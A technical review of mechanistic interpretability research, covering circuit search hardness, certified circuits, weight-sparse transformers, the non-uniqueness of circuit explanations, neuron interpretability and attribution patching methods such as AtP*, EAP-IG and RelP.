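*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), one of ARC's clearest successes, describes a method that estimates a network's expected output from its weights instead of running it on sample inputs. The method is more efficient than sampling for wide MLPs with random initial weights. Training adds structure that such a method doesn't account for, and ARC plans to supply that structure as extra advice. For this problem, trained networks therefore look harder than random ones.

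### Tiny trained networks that resist explanation

If training reliably produced simple mechanisms, very small trained networks should be easy to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The researchers have mostly studied recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

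ARC counts an explanation as good if it lets us predict the network's accuracy from the weights at least as efficiently as running the network on random examples. For a full understanding, ARC also requires that the amount the explanation leaves to coincidence be no greater than the amount of selection applied by training.

| Parameters | Neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
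| 10 | 2 | 2 | Above 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The ten-parameter network divides its inputs into six regions, and within each region its output follows a linear formula. By checking the regions one by one, the researchers estimated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to be as precise. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so even for the 32-parameter network the researchers needed shortcuts based on approximate symmetries, which were roughly as efficient as sampling.

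In the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what five neurons do. One roughly tracks the largest number before the latest input, and another tracks how much the latest input raises that maximum. Others compare the latest input with the largest number seen so far, in some cases leaving out one position. Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but it has 22 neurons, and they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and small errors in the approximations add up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to predict the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

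This failure arose mainly because it is hard to explain what the sixteen neurons do together, and the explanation had to meet a much stricter standard than the usual faithfulness tests. The size of the search matters little, since sixteen neurons have only 65,536 subsets and a program could test every possible circuit. AlgZoo is evidence against the hope that training produces simple mechanisms, but it doesn't show how hard circuits are to find in larger networks.

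### The price of a guarantee

Hadad and colleagues tested circuit search itself on small trained vision networks. The components were individual neurons for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image, for the other three datasets. The researchers ran the same greedy search in two ways. The ordinary version deleted a component if the circuit still matched the network on sampled images without it. The certified version deleted a component only if a verifier, a program that proves facts about neural networks, could show that the two would match on every input in a small region around those images.

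For the proof, they combined the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then had to show that the two outputs differed by no more than a fixed tolerance for every input in the region. They found one circuit for each of 100 batches of images.

| Dataset | Sampled search | Certified search | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits that stayed faithful |
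|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the certified circuits stayed faithful under small changes to the input. They were on average between 2% and 26% larger than the sampled ones, but finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long.

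A second experiment let the ablated components take any values they might have on inputs in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages stayed faithful, depending on the dataset and method. The certified circuits again all stayed faithful, and they were similar in size to the others. On MNIST they had 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20. The slowest searches, on CIFAR-10, took about 90 minutes each.

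These results partly support the objection. The trained networks contained circuits that were both compact and robust, and a simple greedy search was enough to find them once it used a better test. The ordinary circuits in these models were fragile because the tests used to find them were weak. However, each network was small enough for a verifier to handle. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models, although they are improving quickly.

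### Monotonic tests and hitting sets

Hadad and colleagues combined their two guarantees into a test that requires a circuit to match the network on every input in a region, whatever allowed values the ablated components take. This test is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes still passes when components are added to it.

Suppose a circuit passes the test and we add one component to it. While that component was ablated, the circuit passed for every value the component was allowed to take. The component now computes its value from the input, so if that value is among the allowed ones, the larger circuit passes too. This argument requires the allowed values to come from a set of inputs at least as broad as the region being tested. It also requires that any mixture of values from different inputs be allowed, because the new component's value may come from a different input than the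 others.

A monotonic test also lets a program look for the very smallest circuit, using the groups from which every faithful circuit needs at least one member. Hadad and colleagues call these groups blocking sets, and their method works as follows:

1. Remove each component from the full network on its own, and record the ones whose removal breaks it.
2. Use a standard solver to find the smallest set with at least one member from every recorded group. This is called a minimum hitting set.
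3. Test whether the hitting set is a faithful circuit. If it is, stop.
4. Otherwise, test pairs of components that contain no group already on the list, then triples, and repeat steps 2 and 3 after each round.

Suppose a network has five components, A to E. Removing A breaks it, and so does removing B and C together or C and D together. The smallest hitting set is {A, C}. No faithful circuit can be smaller, because no single component is in all three groups. If {A, C} passes the test, it is the smallest faithful circuit. If it fails, there must be a blocking set that the program hasn't found yet.

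The computation grows quickly with the size of the groups. For 144 components, testing all groups of up to three could take almost 498,000 proofs. Hadad and colleagues stopped at groups of three. The greedy circuit was still sometimes exactly as small as the lower bound, which proves that it was the smallest possible. Some of the hitting sets also passed the faithfulness test. On these networks, an NP-hard problem was sometimes solvable in practice, as the objection predicts. But confirming this required a verifier, and the method has not been tried on anything like a language model.

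### Training networks with fewer connections

Developers could also try to produce the helpful structure on purpose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with mostly zero weights. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others.

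They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an optimiser learned which components to keep and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. At the same accuracy, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted text equally well.

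The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the type of closing quote. A circuit that detects whether a list is nested needs seven components and four connections. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day analysing each in detail.

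Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser at a fixed size produces simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

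Other sparse models have compact circuits. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a circuit of 20 neurons for each of 16 story prompts, with an average faithfulness of 1.01. Removing the circuit cut the probability of the right word to a median of 12% of its original value. For some prompts, much of the probability remained, which suggests that the model had other ways to predict the same word.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of circuits. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the performance lost by deleting it, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights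 passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still have no simple description that passes the test.

Sparsity doesn't remove the worst case either. The clique network from the hardness proof is sparse, since each line neuron is connected to only two dot neurons. Gao and colleagues still relied on a heuristic search and had to remove some superfluous components by hand.

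### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

The small circuits may not even show how the sparse models work. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size. Drori then used the same pruning method to look for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The method found a circuit of about 30 components that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about ten components for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

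In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it wasn't relying on that shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on the original prompts. Many of those circuits used only the shortcut and failed when both names had the same gender.

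Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. A search that rewards only small size and good performance can assemble a circuit from parts that do something different in the full model. Drori replaced deleted activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which might have given larger but more faithful circuits. Part of the 16-fold reduction may come from circuits that perform the task differently from the full model, and checking this would require repeating the comparison with a stricter test.

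Gao and colleagues have some evidence that their sparse model shares mechanisms with dense models. Their circuit for nested lists averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability.

They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they describe the work as preliminary. They suggest applying the method to narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, in the most capable models.

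Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studied image-recognition transformers with 70% or 90% of their weights removed. Their circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as before, respectively, but were no smaller as a share of the remaining weights.

Dense models also have a problem that better components alone may not solve. Their features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so weights can link unrelated features. Researchers call these links interference weights (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They can be strong between features that never interact on real text, which makes a circuit hard to read from the weights even when every feature in it is understandable.

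## Is there a single correct circuit to find?

Faster computers would help us search for circuits, but they wouldn't settle which circuit is correct. Even if a network is small enough for a program to test every possible circuit, many different circuits can pass. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

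### A tiny network with 85 perfect circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small MLP to compute XOR. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, with 18 connections. There are only about 262,000 ways to keep some connections and delete the rest, so the researchers could run every possible circuit as a separate network. They found 85 that always gave the right answer.

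The tests covered all four combinations of XOR inputs, so these circuits can't fail on new inputs, as circuits that match a model only on a set of test prompts can. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by connections that do nothing, since the test didn't require them to be minimal. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser candidates still did not single out one explanation.

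A circuit shows which parts of the network are enough to produce the answer, but not what they compute. To interpret the 85 circuits, the researchers treated each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If any activation above 0.3 counts as a 1, the neuron computes OR. If only activations above 0.7 count, it computes AND. Both readings fit the activations, and the choice between them changes what the next layer seems to compute, so the possibilities multiply. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total, for a network of seven neurons.

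### Starting from an algorithm

Researchers can also search in the opposite direction. They write down an algorithm that might explain the behaviour, then look for neurons that carry out its steps. There are several ways to compute XOR from two inputs, A and B, including these:

- (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), where NAND gives 0 only if both inputs are 1
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The two algorithms have the same output but different intermediate steps:

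| A | B | A OR B | A NAND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An interchange intervention tests whether a network follows these steps. Suppose an analyst thinks that a particular neuron computes A NAND B. The analyst first runs the algorithm on the inputs 1 and 1, but replaces the NAND value with the one for 0 and 0. This changes NAND from 0 to 1, and the output also changes from 0 to 1. The analyst then runs the network on 1 and 1, but gives the neuron the activation it had on 0 and 0. If the network's output also changes to 1, it matches the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the two outputs match.

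Méloux and colleagues tried every group of neurons and found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each of the two algorithms they tested. The test therefore identified neither the algorithm nor its location in the network. They count 56 ways to compute XOR within the depth they allowed, so they left most untested.

Larger networks had even more explanations. The researchers trained networks on logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they could search only the last few layers exhaustively, and these contained 3,209 valid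 circuits.

The mappings in these experiments could only assign neurons to steps of an algorithm, and more flexible mappings make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under assumptions it calls reasonable, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, as long as a layer's activations still differ from one input to the next, a complicated mapping can recover the input and compute the algorithm's steps itself. In the paper's experiments on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, the mappings still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves the IOI task.

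Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which are weighted sums of activations. But that assumes networks store information linearly. Without some such assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that other methods, even causal analyses, can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. They argue that identifiability is critical to understanding why the field is prone to false discoveries.

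### Neurons, heads or learned features?

The XOR experiments use neurons as components. In a language model, the analyst could also choose attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or the features of an auxiliary network. Each choice gives a different set of possible circuits.

Neurons would be the obvious choice if each had one job. But many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across several neurons. Two neurons can store three features in this way:

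| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Z | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect X, a later neuron multiplies each activation by the matching number in X's row and adds the results. The total is 1 if only X is active, and −0.5 if only Y or only Z is, so a neuron that ignores negative totals responds only to X. The features interfere when they are active together (X and Y give a total of 0.5), so the scheme works best for features that rarely occur at the same time. But neuron 1 takes part in all three features, so we can't describe it as the neuron for any one of them.

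This led many researchers to abandon neurons for sparse autoencoders, which try to recover the underlying features. The features they find depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds as one way autoencoders fail, so two analysts of the same model may start with different components.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the move away from neurons was based on a misreading of the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. Re-examination showed that no later part of the network reads the car feature from those neurons.

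The circuit came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

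Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The Qwen3-32B figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. Cammarata regards this as a single function that has branched out, but a stricter judge might count more than one.

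A better test of a description is whether it predicts anything. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a different Qwen model. Given only a description, a judge could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the comparison was random text. The researchers also found that most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

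Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in unrelated prompts about John the Ripper (a password-cracking tool) and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

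A circuit made of readable neurons may still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their loss (prediction error) within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These are the neurons needed to predict text in general, so the circuit for a single behaviour could be far smaller, as the sparse neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues suggest.

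If neurons are as clean as this research suggests, analysts could start from the same components. They would still have to choose among circuits, as in the XOR network, where all 85 circuits consist of ordinary neurons.

### Backup components

Networks often have more than one way to produce an answer, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small show, and it's not obvious which of them belong in the circuit. Imagine a simpler model with one main head and one backup head that does nothing unless the main head is missing:

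| Heads intact | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both | 3.0 |
| Main head only | 3.0 |
| Backup head only | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.0 |

Ablating the main head reduces performance by only 0.2, and ablating the backup doesn't reduce it at all. Testing components one at a time would therefore make both heads look unimportant, even though the behaviour disappears when both are ablated.

Testing faithfulness creates the opposite problem. The main head alone has a faithfulness of 1, but the backup alone reaches 0.93 because ablating the main head activates it. A search could therefore return only the backup, which does nothing in the intact model. The backup can be left out of the circuit if the goal is to explain how the model normally produces the answer, but not if the goal is to stop the model from producing it.

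Other models have similar redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites McGrath and colleagues, who named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect, and Dutta and colleagues, who found several pathways in Llama-2 7B writing the same answer at the same time. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### Different circuits for the same task

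When a model has several routes to an answer, small differences in the prompts can affect which one a search keeps. Researchers who find different circuits for two sets of prompts may then wrongly conclude that the model handles them differently. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target.

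The words in each prompt were about equally common in the model's training data. The researchers compared four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. For each condition, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia language models of different sizes, with new prompts each time. This produced 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. Circuits for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits from the more common bands were 71.7% accurate on rarer words.

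To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions. They then added the edges they had classed as specific to one band and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the table, overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit, and gains are in percentage points.

| Model size | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
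|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The supposedly specific edges helped almost as much on the other bands as on their own. This small advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers ablated with averages instead of values from other prompts. Makou and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer between rare and common words to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

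Repeated runs on the same band also gave very different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit was about as accurate on the other runs' prompts as on its own. However, in the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy. Results were similar on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject.

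The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers in which the opening token determines whether the model copies a word from the prompt or looks up the answer in a memorised table. In six of these models, they confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

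This is good evidence that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, but weaker evidence for a single mechanism. The transfer tests compare only answers, so two algorithms that both solve the copying task would pass, as would all 85 XOR circuits. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between frequency bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time. But the swaps worked best in layers close to the output, where the model may already have computed the answer. The heads known to carry out this kind of copying were concentrated in the edges that all conditions shared, which is a more direct sign of a common mechanism.

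Many studies would have missed these differences because they use a more lenient test. It keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has an edge in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. In the largest model, using this test raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

### Consistency and specificity

Even a circuit that passes the usual tests may reveal little about a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined two further properties of circuits in five language models on six tasks, including IOI, addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. A circuit is consistent if the same components matter across examples of a task, and specific if it matters more for its own task than for others.

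They used gradient-based scores to select the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples per task. Each task's circuit consisted of every component selected in at least half of the examples. They did this with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as components (234 to 1,188 per model), and again with individual neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000).

They measured consistency as the share of each example's circuit that the task circuit covers. To measure specificity, they took the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit and subtracted the average accuracy it lost when they ablated the other tasks' circuits. A difference of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit reduces its accuracy no more than ablating another task's circuit does on average. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

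| Components | Scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent, but largely because the same components appeared in the circuits for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attended mainly to the beginning of the text, whatever the task. Addition was an exception, because ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and only 25% on other tasks.

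Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples of a task. For most tasks, ablating those few did far more damage than ablating random neurons. The exceptions were Boolean logic, where the difference was small, and IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Autoencoder features, tested only in Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

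Component size probably explains part of this. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so ablating a whole block is likely to affect many tasks. The top 10% of neurons includes more than 20,000 for each example, and many of those may have only a marginal effect that varies with the wording.

The scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. For heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Li and Subramani found substantial sharing even between addition and science questions, which suggests that many shared components are needed regardless of the task. Several earlier studies had instead interpreted shared components as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm.

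### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it's useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, on which researchers should judge an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour and helps them control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but give identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

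The analogy is limited, however, because the two formulations give the same predictions for every experiment, while two circuits may do so only for the experiments already run. The pragmatic view therefore works best when researchers can directly measure whether an explanation does what they need.

Neurons can be useful for detection and steering even if other neurons would have worked too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. A circuit's predictions about new prompts can also be useful, as long as someone tests them. The IOI circuit's successful prediction about repeated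 names is still useful even if another circuit would have led to it too.

Removing an ability is harder, because a developer has to disable every route to the behaviour. Testing the model's answers afterwards may not show whether this worked. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

Changing one behaviour without affecting others requires a circuit specific to that behaviour. Li and Subramani warn that editing whole weight matrices to change a single fact may affect other behaviours that use the same matrices. They consider this less of a problem for methods that adjust particular directions in the activations.

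The overlap between two circuits is also unreliable evidence, on its own, of whether a model handles two tasks in the same way. Repeated searches on a single task can find circuits that overlap as little as those for different tasks, and a high overlap may come from general-purpose parts.

Non-uniqueness is most serious when an analyst wants to know why a model gave an answer. In Christiano's camera example, the model's prediction of a smiling face could reflect either a real person or a tampered camera. Finding a circuit for the harmless explanation rules out the other only if the tests include an intervention on which the two would give different results.

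## How do gradient scores stand in for causal tests?

Most circuit searches begin with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of every activation patch at once. Neel Nanda introduced the technique in 2022, and most later methods fix one of its failures.

### Replacing a run with a slope

Let M be the metric (such as the logit difference), a the component's activation on the clean prompt, and d the change needed to turn a into its value on the contrasting prompt. Activation patching measures

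true effect = M(a + d) − M(a)

This requires running the model again with a + d in place of a. Attribution patching skips that run and calculates

estimate = (gradient of M at a) × d

The gradient is the slope of M, or how much M changes for each unit of change in a. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that the estimate comes from a Taylor expansion, which writes M(a + d) as M(a), plus the gradient times d, plus terms that depend on how M curves. Attribution patching drops the curvature terms, so the estimate is exact if M changes linearly with a, and close if d is small or M curves only slightly. An activation is usually a list of numbers, so the program multiplies each number's change by its own gradient and adds the results.

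A single backward pass is enough for every component because the program calculates gradients from the output back, one layer at a time. The gradient for an activation depends only on the gradients of the things it feeds into and the local slopes between them, so the program can reuse each result for everything earlier in the network. Training uses the same procedure to adjust billions of parameters at once. The program also needs two forward passes, one on each prompt, to find d.

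The table compares the two approaches for 100 pairs of prompts. The last row uses an example from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which counts each neuron separately at each of 1,024 token positions.

| Components | Number | Patched runs for exact tests | Passes for attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 14,400 | 300 |
| Edges in GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 3.2 million | 300 |
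| Neurons in Chinchilla 70B | 2.7 billion | 270 billion | 300 |

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the 300 passes take about as much computation as 400 forward passes. Exact patching takes 36 times as much for the heads and about 8,000 times as much for the edges.

Exact tests can be made faster. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cuts ACDC's running time on GPT-2 by about 80% by keeping full numerical precision only for the attention head under test, but the search still needs a separate run for every edge.

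### A good estimate and a bad one

Suppose a component contributes 3a − 0.1a² to the logit difference, where its activation a is 2 on the clean prompt and 1 on the contrasting prompt. Patching in the contrasting activation lowers the logit difference from 5.6 to 2.9, a true effect of −2.7. The gradient estimate multiplies the slope at a = 2, which is 2.6, by the change in activation, d = −1, to get −2.6. This is off by about 4%, which is too little to matter for ranking components.

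Attention can be much worse. An attention head scores the earlier tokens and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the gap between their scores. Suppose the head adds four times this weight to the logit difference, and patching an earlier component changes s from 6 to 0:

| | Clean prompt | After patching |
|---|---|---|
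| Score gap, s | 6 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to logit difference | 3.99 | 2.00 |

The true effect is −1.99. But at s = 6 the attention weight is saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.01. Multiplying this slope by −6 gives an estimate of −0.06, which is more than 30 times too small. A component that halves the attention weight therefore appears to have almost no effect.

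In the opposite direction, the estimate is too large. If s is 0 on the clean prompt and patching raises it to 6, the slope at the start is 1 and the estimate is 6, three times the true effect. Kramár and colleagues worry less about overestimates because researchers usually go on to actually patch the top-scoring components, which exposes false positives, whereas components that score near zero never get that test.

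### AtP*: attention saturation and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons for false negatives, and their improved method, AtP*, has a repair for each.

For saturated attention, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the recalculated weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5. Multiplying this change by 4, the slope of the output with respect to the weight, gives −1.99, which is exactly right because the rest of the example is linear. Doing this for every head in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

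The other cause is that a component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

To prevent this, the program repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate rises to 2.0, so the component no longer looks negligible. Kramár and colleagues found that this method helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

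The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and measured how much computation each method took to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching did better than every other method tested, including patching random groups of components, and the two repairs improved it further.

### From components to edges

Scores for whole components don't show which connections matter. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues used to improve on ACDC, scores an edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Both quantities come from the same three passes, so each extra edge takes only one more multiplication to score.

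EAP still depends on the slope at a single point, so it does not work with some useful metrics. ACDC's default metric, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions, is at its minimum of zero before patching, so its slope there is zero for every edge.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced EAP-IG to deal with both problems. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the slope along a path instead of measuring it at one end. EAP-IG blends the numerical representations of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. In the attention example, the slope at the clean prompt gives an estimate of −0.06. Averaging over five evenly spaced values of s gives −1.39, and averaging over 50 gives −1.93. The paper uses five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP.

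A variant blends the activations inside the network one layer at a time. That multiplies the work by the number of layers, so five steps become 60 in GPT-2 small.

On each of six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the results of exact patching, and EAP's correlation was lower. But EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact one than EAP's. It was better mainly at picking out the top 50 or so. This made a large difference in subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between words like "is" and "are". EAP's circuits for this task failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP underrated the edge that carries the input to the first MLP, which almost everything else relied on.

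### Relevance patching

Gradients through a deep network's many nonlinear steps can be very noisy. Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among the parts that contributed to it. RelP needs the same three passes as attribution patching.

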